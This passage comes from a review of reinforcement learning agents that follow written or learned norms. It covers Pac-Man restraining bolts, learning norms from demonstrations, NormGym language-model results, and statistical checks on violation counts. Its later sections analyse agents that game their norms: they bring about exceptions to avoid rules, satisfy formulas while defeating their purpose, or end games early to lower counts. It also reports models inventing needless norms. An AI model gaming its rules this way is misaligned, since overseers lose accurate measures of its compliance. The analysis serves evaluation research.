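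Training failed to produce good policies for the other three norm bases, all of which combine the hungry norm with a ban on eating some or all ghosts. Neufeld and colleagues explain that the penalty for missing the deadline comes too late. Pac-Man is penalised as soon as it eats a forbidden ghost, but it is penalised for failing to eat one only when its score reaches 100, long after it could have headed for a power pellet. Q-learning passes a penalty back through earlier moves gradually, as with the delivery robot's reward, so the agent learns to avoid ghosts well before it learns that avoiding them is a mistake. Under the hungry norm alone, the agent receives 200 points as soon as it eats a ghost, which encourages the behaviour the norm requires.

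This explanation fits the pattern, but the images may not be the only cause, because DQN also did badly on the hungry vegan norm base when it used features. It did learn the hungry vegetarian norm base with features, so the images probably made an existing weakness worse. Neufeld and colleagues suggest giving the agent intermediate rewards for progress towards meeting a duty, but these would need to be carefully adapted to norms, as the original restraining bolt did.

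Even in these experiments, the game supplied the labels that drive the automata, so the agent did not have to recognise violations from the images. Neufeld and colleagues warn that errors in labels learned from images could slow training and lead to worse policies.

### Comparison with earlier methods

The deep agents broke the vegan norm less often than any earlier Pac-Man agent with a comparable maze and test. However, most of the earlier results come from the larger maze, where the highest score without ghosts is 1,370:

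| Method | Maze | Ghosts eaten per game, without and with the norm | Share of permitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor, hungry agent | 20 by 11 | 1.74 → 0.043 | 88% |
| Policy fixes, six moves ahead | 20 by 11 | 1.65 → 0.02 | 92% |
| Restraining bolt, DQN | 5 by 18 | 3.71 → 0.0089 | 87% |
| Restraining bolt, PPO | 5 by 18 | 3.64 → 0.0048 | 84% |

The share for policy fixes assumes that Adam and Eiter's maze has the same maximum score as the one Neufeld and colleagues used in 2022. Neufeld and colleagues point out that ghosts are easier to avoid in the larger maze, so the difference in size does not explain the deep agents' lower counts. The deep agents' norm-blind baselines also ate about twice as many ghosts as the earlier baselines, so complying required a larger change in behaviour. The deep agents complied better than the earlier agents but did not earn a larger share of the permitted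 points.

Neufeld and colleagues also cite Noothigattu and colleagues (2019), whose agent ate 0.03 ghosts per game. This agent is a different kind of comparison, because nobody gave it the norm. *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the work, describes how the agent inferred the constraint from examples of compliant play.

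The closest comparison is with the network versions of policy fixes and OFTEN-DEEPRL, whose results come from Lopez-Miguel and colleagues. The mazes are probably the same. Adam and Eiter list a small standard maze of 20 by 7 cells with two ghosts, which would measure 18 by 5 without its outer wall. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues' scores are also in the range expected for that maze. A smaller maze would also help explain why policy fixes left 0.19 vegan violations per game in those tests but only 0.02 to 0.05 in Adam and Eiter's two-ghost maze of 20 by 11 cells.

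Under the vegan norm, both restraining-bolt agents had fewer violations and higher scores than OFTEN-DEEPRL, which ate 0.06 ghosts per game and scored 825. Results were mixed under the vegetarian norm, where OFTEN-DEEPRL ate 0.03 protected ghosts per game and scored 1,139. DQN scored higher (1,214) but committed more violations (0.053), while PPO committed slightly fewer (0.024) but scored only 963. A designer who cares about both measures therefore has no clear reason to prefer the bolt under the vegetarian norm.

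The restraining bolt does not need the abstract model of the game that the other two methods require, and it has no planner to slow down each training step. But its agents trained on more game steps, and searching for penalties multiplied that training by several hundred.

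## Agents that must learn the norms first

People wrote nearly all the norms discussed so far as rules or formulas and gave them to the agent. But nobody writes down how gently to pull away from a junction or where a café queue should bend. A newcomer has to learn such norms from examples, other people's behaviour or their disapproval. Al Nahian and colleagues guided agents with a model that had learned to tell normative behaviour from other behaviour. These agents acted normatively more often than agents trained on the task alone.

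For a simple prohibition, as in vegan Pac-Man, learned norms can work about as well as given ones. They work much worse in NormGym, which tests the same agent with a stated norm and with one it must discover.

### Inferring a penalty from examples

Noothigattu and colleagues gave their Pac-Man agent 100 recorded games instead of a rule against eating ghosts. Another program played these games, and they had trained it with a penalty of 1,000 points for each ghost it ate. It moved at random 3 per cent of the time to imitate human error. The researchers had therefore already written the norm into the penalty, and the experiment tested whether an agent could recover it from examples.

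The learner used inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to the rewards that would explain it. Noothigattu and colleagues assumed that these rewards depended on four events, and the method estimated a weight for each:

| Event | Points in the game | Inferred weight |
|---|---|---|
| Eating a food pellet | 10 | 2.84 |
| Clearing the maze | 500 | 55.07 |
| Eating a ghost | 200 | −970.59 |
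| Dying | −500 | −234.34 |

Only the signs and ratios of the weights matter. In the learned reward, eating a ghost is the worst event in the game, about four times as bad as dying. In the demonstrator's reward it was at most twice as bad as dying, so the learner inferred a stricter norm than the demonstrator followed. This does little harm here, but an agent that had to weigh this norm against another could favor it too strongly.

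The agent mentioned earlier was trained on these weights. It averaged 0.03 ghosts per game, close to the supervisor's result with a written norm. That is three ghosts in 100 games, too few to show which did better, because the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.006 to 0.09.

Noothigattu and colleagues also built an agent that switches between this norm-following policy and a norm-blind one. A weight λ sets how much the norm matters, from 0 for the task alone to 1 for the norm alone. The agent ate many ghosts with λ at 0.215 or below and almost none above 0.22, so a designer has little room to choose a behavior in between. At moderate values of λ, the agent followed the norm-blind policy until it ate a power pellet, then the norm-following one until the ghosts stopped being scared. An observer can always see which policy the agent is using.

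The learner had an easy problem because "ghosts eaten" was one of the four events, so it only had to find the sign and size of one weight. Scheutz and Little's *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* reports a failure in a simulated supermarket. After about 50 hours of computing, inverse reinforcement learning had recovered the reward for reaching the shopping baskets and the penalty for each step, but nothing useful about the norms. The paper proposes a simpler way to learn from demonstrations.

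### Copying compliant shoppers

Their agent watches others shop and sorts the actions it sees in each state:

- If every demonstrator takes the same action there, that action is obligatory.
- If demonstrators take different actions, all of these are permitted.
- Any action that nobody takes is forbidden.

The agent then learns its task by Q-learning, but chooses only among the permitted actions. Scheutz and Little tested this on the walk to the baskets, using 1,000 demonstrations from a trained Q-learning agent. Of the 349 cells where the learner had a decision to make, 278 had an obligatory action, so there was little left to learn. The agent reached the baskets nearly every time from the start of training, whereas ordinary Q-learning took about 1,500 episodes to become reliable.

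In this simulator, monitors check for violations such as taking another shopper's cart, leaving without paying and returning food to the wrong shelf. An ordinary Q-learning agent learning a full shopping trip could commit more than 50 violations per episode early in training. Scheutz and Little list no penalty for violations among the rewards for this task, but they penalised the agent that supplied the basket demonstrations by 50 points per violation.

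The paper states that its own agent never violates a norm, during or after training. This follows from the agent's design rather than from a count of violations. An agent that only copies demonstrators' actions will comply if the demonstrators comply, every action has a predictable result, and the state includes everything the norms depend on. For the walk to the baskets, the state contained only the agent's position, so an action learned in an empty aisle would still be obligatory if another shopper stood in the way.

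The experiment also moved some of the violations to the demonstrator, which committed them while learning from penalties. Human demonstrators who already know the norms would avoid these violations.

Most of the 278 obligations tell the agent which way to walk and are not norms in any ordinary sense. Scheutz and Little concede that an "obligatory" action may just be the best one. If every demonstrator takes a slow route, the learner must take it too. An agent that slips into a cell no demonstrator visited has no guidance, so Scheutz and Little limit their claims to predictable environments.

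More general norms came from comparing two shopping trips, one for chicken and one for lettuce, and looking for facts that changed between places that both trips visited. The resulting norms were duties to get a basket, put food in it, pay and leave. The duty to pay matches a norm that the simulator checks, but putting food in the basket is only part of the task, and a customer who found nothing to buy would violate that duty.

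Demonstrations show what a norm requires more clearly than how much it matters. *MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by having an expert compare pairs of behaviours instead of choosing a penalty in points. In one test, an agent earned points for using a fire extinguisher but had to learn from 50 synthetic demonstrations that it should rescue people. After ten comparisons it consistently saved all six people, and after 25 it also spent about as much time on the fire as the expert's preferences allowed.

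### Combining written and learned norms

An agent can also receive some norms in writing and learn the rest. *HAVA* (Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) uses written rules for safety and legal norms, learns social norms from data, and summarises the agent's compliance with both in a number called its reputation.

The reputation w lies between 0 and 1. When the agent violates a norm, w falls, to 0 if the violation is large enough. After each compliant action it rises by

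α(eʷ − 1) + 0.001

where α sets how quickly the agent regains its reputation. With α = 10, four compliant actions take w from 0 to 0.001, 0.012, about 0.13 and then 1. The agent receives only w times any positive reward, and any loss is multiplied by 2 − w. A bad reputation therefore makes the task less profitable until the agent has behaved well for a while.

Varys and colleagues illustrate this on a grid with a lawn that the agent should avoid and a goal worth 100 points. They calculated the value of three routes:

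| α | Worst route across the lawn | Less serious crossing | Route around the lawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86 | 76 | 67 |
| 5 | 15 | 75 | 67 |
| 1.2 | −8 | 27 | 67 |

With α = 5, an agent that takes the worst route reaches the goal with a reputation of only 0.26, so it loses most of the 100 points. A lower α never reduces the value of the compliant route, just as a larger penalty for taking wood did not affect the merchant that left the trees alone. But how much reward a violation loses depends on when the next reward arrives. An agent that crosses early in a long journey loses little, because it has time to recover its reputation before it reaches the goal.

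The main experiment was a traffic simulation in which a car had to cross a busy junction. The written norms were a 50 km/h speed limit and the rules of priority. The learned norms were ranges of acceptable speed, which a model had inferred from simulated human drivers. Varys and colleagues compared agents with both kinds of norm and with only one, but included no norm-blind agent:

| Driver | Time steps to cross | Behaviour |
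|---|---|---|
| Simulated humans | 217–225 | Give way, sometimes exceed the limit |
| Both kinds of norm | 225 | Gives way |
| Written norms only | About 150 | Accelerates abruptly to avoid waiting |
| Learned norms only | About 160 | Crosses without giving way |

Violations of the social norms were measured in km/h rather than counted. The car with both the social and the written norms deviated from human driving by a median of 0 km/h and a mean of 0.8 km/h. It could not break the written norms, because the simulator replaced any forbidden speed with the nearest permitted one.

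Varys and colleagues switched off the simulator's safety rules for the car that had only learned norms, which complicates the comparison. They conclude that this car endangers others because it cannot tell serious norms from minor ones. But a written priority rule backed only by a loss of reputation might also have failed, and a learned one might have worked if it had been enforced. The experiment therefore supports enforcing important norms more clearly than it supports writing them.

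The car with only learned norms also drove above the speed limit, as the simulated humans did. This is better evidence against relying on data alone, since the model had learned a common violation as if it were acceptable behaviour.

### Learning by watching a community

Copying fails when the newcomer has a different task from everyone else, so it needs to know why the others act as they do. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024), an agent looks for behaviour that self-interest does not explain. The agents gather apples near a river that someone must clean. If a hungry agent walks past apples in another agent's territory, the learning agent judges a norm against taking them to be more probable.

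Suppose a learner gives a norm a starting probability of 5 per cent, and walking past the apples is four times as likely if the norm exists. Each time the learner sees this, the odds in favour of the norm rise fourfold, so five sightings take its probability above 95 per cent. At that level, the learner adopts the norm without any need for punishment and plans its own actions around it.

The learner watched three agents that followed five norms, and considered 68 possible ones. Watching for longer led it to adopt more of the real norms but also more false ones. After 75 steps it had adopted only 25 per cent of the real norms, and 47 per cent of the norms it had adopted were real. After 300 steps it had adopted 83 per cent of the real norms, but only 32 per cent of those it had adopted were real, so it followed about 13 norms, of which nine were false.

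Some of the false norms came from coincidence. The other agents cleaned the river regularly, so the learner never saw anyone move while the river was very dirty, and inferred that moving was forbidden then. Other false norms overlapped with real ones, such as a duty to clean at a slightly different level of dirt. The learner judged each norm separately, so evidence for one also counted towards similar norms. It also doubted a farmer's real duty to pay a cleaner in apples, because the farmer often failed to catch up with the cleaner.

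Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan report the agents' beliefs and welfare, but not how often the learner violated norms. Groups that followed all five norms earned more and kept more of their apple fields alive than groups that followed none. As new agents replaced old ones, the community kept its prohibition on eating too many apples, even when agents lived only 50 steps. It forgot its obligations even when agents lived 600 steps, which suggests that an unwritten norm can disappear if newcomers rarely see others follow it.

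### Stated and hidden norms in NormGym

Li and colleagues test newcomers that can see both behaviour and sanctions. The newcomer enters a place such as a café, in a community of six to ten agents, and has to reach a target and then leave. A hidden norm requires every agent, for example, to leave by the left door, move only on even-numbered turns, bend their queue to the left or sit in an area that matches their shirt colour. A red cross marks any agent that breaks the norm. The 50 norms are arbitrary so that a language model can't rely on customs it already knows.

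The newcomer has 200 steps to learn. A language model writes down what it believes the norm to be and revises this as it goes. Li and colleagues then fix its final belief and test it in 150 new episodes in the same café and 150 in other places. In each, the shortest route to the goal breaks the norm. They tested seven language models, and also trained deep Q-networks separately on each norm for a million steps. The table gives the percentage of episodes that each agent completed without a violation:

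| Agent | Source of the norm | Same café | New place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm-blind planner | None | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Stated | 90.7 | 88.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Learned | 55.3 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Learned | 44.0 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Learned | 24.0 | 16.7 |
| Best of four smaller language models | Learned | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Better of two deep Q-networks | Learned | 12.7 | 2.0 |

The best human performance on each of 25 norms averaged 88 per cent. This shows that people can solve the tasks, but it does not measure how well a typical person does.

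An agent can fail an episode by breaking the norm or by not finishing, so these percentages do not directly show how often it breaks the norm. The separate scores for reaching each goal put limits on that figure. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, it broke the norm in 13 or 14 of the 150 café episodes, or about 9 per cent. When it had to learn the norm, it did so in between 43 and 84 episodes, or 29 to 56 per cent, which is at least three times as often. For Opus 5, the share was between 36 and 45 per cent. The norm-blind planner broke the norm in every episode, but it is a different program, so only the two GPT-5.6 Sol results compare the same agent when it is told the norm and when it must learn it.

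The size of the gap depends on the kind of norm. For norms about doors and areas, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 100 per cent of episodes when told the norm and 69.4 per cent when it had to learn it. For queues, the figures were 91.7 and 20.8 per cent. Even when told the norm, the model failed about 15 per cent of episodes with norms about timing and movement.

The networks scored low for a different reason: penalties during training kept them from finishing most of their tasks. The better network also fell from 12.7 to 2.0 per cent in new places, which suggests that it learned which moves to make in one room instead of a general rule. Opus 5, which had its rule in words, lost only four percentage points.

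The language models learned mostly from their own violations, less from other agents' violations and hardly at all from compliance. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol treated keeping a distance from other social groups as a norm. It observed 173 unsanctioned moves that contradicted this, but revised it only after it was sanctioned itself. An agent that learns this way has to break norms to discover them. Fine-tuning raised a small model's success on unfamiliar norms from 0 to 13.7 per cent, but the model still learned almost nothing from watching others.

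The models also invented norms. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as judge, found that 43 per cent of the rules in Opus 5's final beliefs had no basis in the real norm. Opus 5 correctly described a queue that bent to the left, for example, but added a required exit route and areas to keep out of. It still had the highest success rate of any learner, so many of its inventions must have been harmless or merely inconvenient.

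Norms could be easier to learn in real communities than in this setting, because a language model already knows many real customs. They could also be harder to learn, because real norms change, several apply at once, and people often express disapproval late or not at all.

### Choosing between the two routes

Whether people can correct an agent's norms depends more on whether the agent stores them in a readable form than on whether a person wrote them. People can inspect and change a written norm, as Neufeld and colleagues did when they made the vegan Pac-Man vegetarian. They can also correct some learned norms. A café manager could read Opus 5's belief about the queue and cross out the two invented rules before the model acted on them. Nobody can do this with the traffic model's learned speeds, because they exist only as weights in a neural network.

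Written norms can also be wrong, like the over-cautious ones that kept Pac-Man from winning, but their errors stay the same until someone corrects them. Errors in learned norms depend on what the agent happened to observe.

An agent that misses a norm will probably break it, which raises the violation count, but the count stays the same or falls when an agent invents a norm and restricts itself for no reason. The apple gatherer's nine false norms and the shopper's 278 obligations would look like good behaviour by this count alone, so researchers testing learned norms should also report how many of the norms are real and how much reward the agent gives up.

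An agent that learns norms doesn't need its designer to write them, but in these experiments someone still had to specify the norms or choose which behaviour counted as compliant. The supermarket has monitors, NormGym has a formal condition for each norm, and Pac-Man's demonstrator had a penalty. For norms that really are unwritten, an experimenter can compare the agent with people, as Varys and colleagues did with simulated drivers, but an agent that speeds as often as everyone else would then pass.

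## Checking that a lower count is a real improvement

An agent's violation count can fall even though its behaviour has not improved. The formula that defines a violation may have a gap, or the agent may lose its games before a norm applies. The literature gives readers little help in spotting such cases, so they have to check each result themselves. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) reviewed work published before 4 January 2024. The search returned 605 papers, which were narrowed to 62 according to the introduction and 48 according to the description of the method. Few teams shared a test setting, and most compared an ethical agent with a baseline that made no attempt to represent ethics, rather than with a rival method. The review concludes that systematic benchmarking remains an open problem.

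### Penalising and counting the same thing

A restraining bolt deducts points whenever a formula becomes true, and the experimenter then counts how often the same formula becomes true. If the penalty is large enough and the training works, the count has to fall. A critic can object that such an experiment is circular and shows only that reinforcement learning works. The objection also applies to other methods that change the reward function, which was the most common way to make an agent ethical among the papers that Vishwanath and colleagues classified. They list 22 papers that changed the reward function and eight that changed the policy function.

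Circularity does the most damage when the formula is wrong. In the patient-file example, if the norm base omits the link between file X and privacy, the agent receives no penalty in training and testing shows no violation. More test games would not expose the mistake, because training and testing use the same norm base. The researchers who train and test the agent often choose the norms too. Vishwanath and colleagues found that most of the algorithms they reviewed came with no statement of who decides what is right, and they warn against "anecdotal ethics", methods built around their developers' own moral judgments.

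The objection is strongest for a single prohibition such as the vegan norm. It is weaker when norms conflict, because the penalties then work against each other and training can easily fail. For instance, the image-based agents never learned to combine the hungry deadline with a ban on eating ghosts, although they received penalties for breaking both. Forced violations also test whether the agent avoids traps several moves ahead, which a penalty does not guarantee. An agent can always lower its count by doing nothing, so a low count matters more when the agent also does its task well.

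An experimenter can also count something other than violations of the norm base. In their 2022 tests, Neufeld and colleagues counted the ghosts that Pac-Man ate, whether or not the supervisor had classed the move as forbidden. This is how they discovered that Pac-Man could eat a blue ghost on a power pellet without breaking any norm in the norm base, which a count of the supervisor's violation reports would have missed.

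A held-out test would go further. One person would write the formulas for training, and another, who had read the norms only in plain words, would judge recordings of the agents without knowing which were norm-aware. Suppose the rule is that a merchant may extract wood only when it carries none, and the merchant cuts down a tree, drops the wood and cuts down another. This satisfies the formula, but a judge who knew that the rule was meant to protect the forest would probably count it as a violation. Al Nahian and colleagues applied a similar, partly independent standard. They used a text classifier to provide their agents' training signal, but they describe the resulting policies as "perceived as being more normative", which is a different test from the classifier's own score.

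### Which differences could be chance

If Pac-Man eats ghosts rarely and each one is an independent event, the number it eats in a batch of games follows a Poisson distribution. The variance of this distribution equals its mean, so a count of n has a standard error of about √n. The difference between two counts has a standard error of

√(n₁ + n₂)

The safe agent ate 67 ghosts in 1,000 games without the supervisor and 20 in 1,000 games with it. The difference of 47 has a standard error of √87, or 9.3. Chance alone would produce a gap of five standard errors less than once in a million comparisons. The size of the 70 per cent reduction is less certain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 51 to 82 per cent.

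The same calculation sorts other Pac-Man results, each from 1,000 games per agent:

| Comparison | Ghosts eaten | Difference | Standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry agent, without and with the supervisor | 1,740 and 43 | 1,697 | 42 | 40 |
| Safe agent, without and with the supervisor | 67 and 20 | 47 | 9.3 | 5.0 |
| Supervisor alone, and with norm-guided training added | 43 and 21 | 22 | 8.0 | 2.8 |
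| Supervisor alone, and norm-guided training alone | 43 and 34 | 9 | 8.8 | 1.0 |

A ratio above 2 is the usual sign that a difference is due to more than chance. The last comparison fails this test, so it gives no reason to prefer either method.

The ghosts Pac-Man eats are not quite independent events, because one power pellet makes both ghosts edible. If Pac-Man always ate them in pairs, the standard error for the safe agent would rise from 9.3 to 13.2, and the difference would still be 3.6 standard errors. A misprint would matter more. The safe agent's count of 60 orange ghosts looks too high beside its 7 blue ones. If it should have been 6, the agent would have eaten 13 ghosts without the supervisor and 20 with it, which is not an improvement. The earlier tests make such a misprint unlikely, because the safe agent ate five ghosts in 100 games there. At a rate of 13 per 1,000 games, it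 would eat five or more in only about 1% of such tests.

A count of zero also leaves room for doubt. The supervised vegetarian Pac-Man ate one blue ghost in 100 games, and later, after more training, none in 1,000. If λ is the true number of blue ghosts eaten per game, the chance of eating none in 1,000 games is

e^(−1000λ)

which falls to 5 per cent when λ is 0.003. The result is therefore compatible with a rate of up to about 3 per 1,000 games. It is even compatible with no improvement at all. If the extra training made no difference, the single violation was equally likely to happen in any of the 1,100 games, so it had a 1 in 11 chance of falling in the first 100. To show that violations happen less than once in 10,000 games, an experimenter would need about 30,000 games without any.

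### Variation between trained policies

All these calculations describe particular policies, and another training run could produce a better or worse one. Suppose an experimenter trains K policies and tests each on M games. If the policies' true violation rates have a standard deviation of s, and the average rate is λ, the variance of the reported average is

s²/K + λ/(KM)

The first term comes from differences between policies and the second from differences between games. More games reduce only the second.

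Neufeld and colleagues (2026) reported only the average over 20 policies for each result, so s, the standard deviation between policies, is unknown. Under the vegan norm, their DQN agents ate 0.0089 ghosts per game and their PPO agents ate 0.0048. If all the policies trained with each algorithm were equally good, the difference would be about 16 standard errors. If s were 0.01 for both algorithms, the difference would be only 1.3 standard errors and could be due to chance. The DQN average would also be 0.0089 if 19 policies never ate a ghost and the twentieth ate 0.178 per game. A designer who planned to deploy one of these policies would want to know whether the violations were spread evenly or came mostly from a few policies.

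The comparison with the norm-blind agents does not depend on s in this way. Even if the norm-blind DQN policies had a standard deviation of one ghost per game, their average of 3.71 would have a standard error of 0.22, which is too small for chance differences between training runs to explain the drop to 0.0089.

The supervisor experiments avoid part of the problem by testing an agent with and without the supervisor. But they measure the effect on only one trained policy of each type, and a policy that behaves differently might run into more traps.

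### Games that end before the norm applies

The DQN agents in the 2026 study had a low violation count under the hungry vegan norm base because many of their games ended early. The two norms conflict, so every game that reaches the deadline of 100 points contains at least one violation. The DQN agents missed the deadline 0.4060 times per game and ate 0.0933 ghosts per game, which is about 0.5 violations in total, so at least half of their games must have ended before the deadline. They won 18 per cent of their games.

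The deadline comes at most once per game, so they missed it in 40.6 per cent of games. They ate a ghost in at most 9.33 per cent, and in fewer if they ate several in one game. The share of games with any violation is therefore at most

40.60 + 9.33 = 49.93 per cent

At least half of the games contained no violation, which is possible only if they ended before Pac-Man reached 100 points. Neufeld and colleagues also report that the agents broke both norms in just under 1 per cent of games, so about 51 per cent of games had no violation.

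The shares of games that reached the deadline change the comparison with the norm-blind agents:

| | Norm-blind DQN | DQN with the hungry vegan norms |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlines missed per game | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Games won | 84% | 18% |
| Games that reached 100 points | At least 84% | At most 50% |
| Share of those games in which Pac-Man missed the deadline | At most 77% | At least 81% |

The third row assumes that every win took the score past 100. In games that got that far, the norm-aware agents missed the deadline more often than the norm-blind agents. Their lower count came from games that stopped early, so they had not learned the higher-priority norm. They had learned to avoid eating ghosts, though. Even in games that reached 100 points, they ate far fewer than the norm-blind agents.

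The average score of 44 points gives a clue to how these games ended. Suppose a ghost caught Pac-Man in every game it did not win. Without ghosts, a win is worth at most 995 points, a game lost before the deadline at most −400, and any other loss at most −14. Adding 200 points for each ghost eaten, the average could not exceed

0.181 × 995 − 0.501 × 400 − 0.318 × 14 + 0.0933 × 200 ≈ −6

The reported average is 50 points higher. Pac-Man loses 500 points when caught, so in at least a tenth of the games he neither won nor was caught. Neufeld and colleagues mention no time limit, but in those games Pac-Man most likely wandered until the program ended play.

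They describe this norm base as difficult for DQN, so a careful reader would not be misled. But a summary that gave only total violations would rank DQN, with 0.50 per game, above PPO, with 1.07, even though PPO won 82 per cent of its games and came close to the ideal of exactly one violation per game. Under these norms, an average below 1 is a warning sign. More generally, experimenters should report how often each norm came into force as well as how often the agent broke it.

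### Exceptions that the agent brings about

An agent can also reach the point where a norm would apply and arrange to be exempt. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance, and the taxi that waited until evening so that it could speed is an example. Alcaraz also mentions reports that some people adopted dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns partly to get round the restrictions on going outside. In another example, a tram is allowed to exceed the speed limit only when it is behind schedule. It waits at a stop to collect more passengers, becomes late and then speeds, with a violation count of zero.

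Using an exception is not always avoidance. If an obstacle blocks the road and there is no other route, a car that may then drive on the pavement has done nothing to create its excuse. Alcaraz therefore has the agent learn an extra table, which estimates whether each action will lead to an exception that cancels a norm. The agent is responsible for the exception if it could have taken an action that made this less likely. In the simplest version of the method, the agent chooses its actions in this order:

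1. Minimise violations.
2. Minimise acts that a norm would have forbidden if the agent had not brought about the exception.
3. Maximise the task reward.

Waiting and leaving on time tie at the first step, since neither leads to a violation. Waiting loses at the second step, so the tram leaves on time. Alcaraz tested several versions of the method on six examples with only a few states and no randomness. A policy that only maximised reward behaved correctly in one example, while the simplest version of the method did so in four and the most elaborate in all six. Alcaraz designed the examples as well as the method, and accepts that readers may disagree about the correct behaviour in one of them. The results show that an agent can learn to avoid such loopholes, but not how often agents exploit them in larger tasks.

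Counts of permitted acts can show signs of avoidance. Neufeld and colleagues gave one Pac-Man agent a rule that after eating a ghost it could eat another of the same colour. The agent broke the vegan norm in 57 games and used the permission in 11 of them. These counts do not prove that it ate the first ghost in order to be allowed the second, but a reader who saw only the number of violations would miss that possibility. For the taxi, it would help to compare how often it drove in the evening with and without the norms, because a taxi without norms can speed at any hour and gains nothing by waiting for the exception.

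### When the labels are wrong

The Pac-Man agents got correct labels from the game, but a robot would have to get its labels from cameras and other sensors, and labelling mistakes would affect both its training and its violation count. Neufeld and colleagues did not test faulty labels, but the effects can be roughly estimated from their vegan penalty of 1,637 points.

Suppose the labelling software misses a share m of the ghosts that Pac-Man eats, at random. The expected penalty for eating one is then

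(1 − m) × 1,637

This exceeds the 200 points a ghost is worth as long as m is below 88 per cent. Random misses therefore leave eating ghosts unprofitable, although they weaken the incentive to detour around them.

False alarms could do more harm. If the software wrongly reported a violation in 1 per cent of moves near a scared ghost, Pac-Man would lose an average of 16 points on each such move. A food pellet is worth only 10 points, so the agent would learn to leave food uneaten whenever a scared ghost was nearby. It would look cautious, and its true violation count might even fall, but it would play worse.

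Missed violations that follow a pattern are worse than random ones. For example, software could plausibly never recognise a scared orange ghost when the agent sees pale colours in greyscale. Eating orange ghosts would then bring no penalty, and the agent would probably eat nearly two per game, as the vegetarian DQN agent did with the blue ghosts it was permitted to eat. An experimenter who used the same software to count violations would get a result close to zero.

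Label errors also limit how small a count an experimenter can measure. With one false alarm per 100 games, the recorded count could not fall below 0.01 per game, which is more than the 0.0089 recorded for the vegan DQN agents. An experimenter can easily test for these problems in a simulator by corrupting some of the labels during training and then counting violations with the correct ones.

### New mazes and new norms

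The 2026 agents played their test games in the maze where they had trained. The ghosts moved differently each time, so the agents could not rely on a fixed route, but they may have learned facts about that maze instead of a general way to avoid eating ghosts. The better of the two deep Q-networks in NormGym did much worse in new places than in the café where it had trained.

Some parts of a norm-aware agent should transfer to a new maze more easily than others. In Neufeld and colleagues' supervisor, the rules for when a ghost is within reach depend on its distance from Pac-Man, so they work in any maze. The extra rule against entering dead ends identifies the dangerous cells by their coordinates, so in another maze it would forbid harmless cells and miss the real dead ends until somebody rewrote it. The learned policy that chooses among the permitted moves may also play badly in a maze it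 wasn't trained on, even if the supervisor works perfectly.

A good test would train norm-blind and norm-aware agents on several mazes and test both on others. Testing only the norm-aware agent in the new mazes could mislead. In a hypothetical example, the norm-blind agent eats 3.7 ghosts per game in familiar mazes but only 1.0 in new ones, because it dies sooner there, while the norm-aware agent eats 0.5 in the new ones. The norms appear to prevent 86 per cent of violations if the baseline is the norm-blind agent's count in familiar mazes, but only half if it is that agent's count in the new mazes.

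Changing a norm after training is a different test. If an experimenter moved the hungry deadline from 100 points to 50, the network would receive the same signal as before, that the duty is pending, until the score reached 50. The signal would not show that the deadline had moved, so the agent would probably eat its first ghost too late. The supervisor handles some norm changes well. When Neufeld and colleagues deleted one rule, the vegan Pac-Man began to eat orange ghosts. However, the supervisor was not built to handle deadlines.

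Tests by other teams would also help, since researchers tend to choose tasks that suit their methods. Vishwanath and colleagues found two papers that used vegan Pac-Man and four that used a game in which agents must put rubbish in a bin instead of throwing it at others, but all four came from the same team. Since then, several Pac-Man studies have used similar mazes and norms, which makes their results easier to compare, but most of these studies come from researchers at TU Wien.
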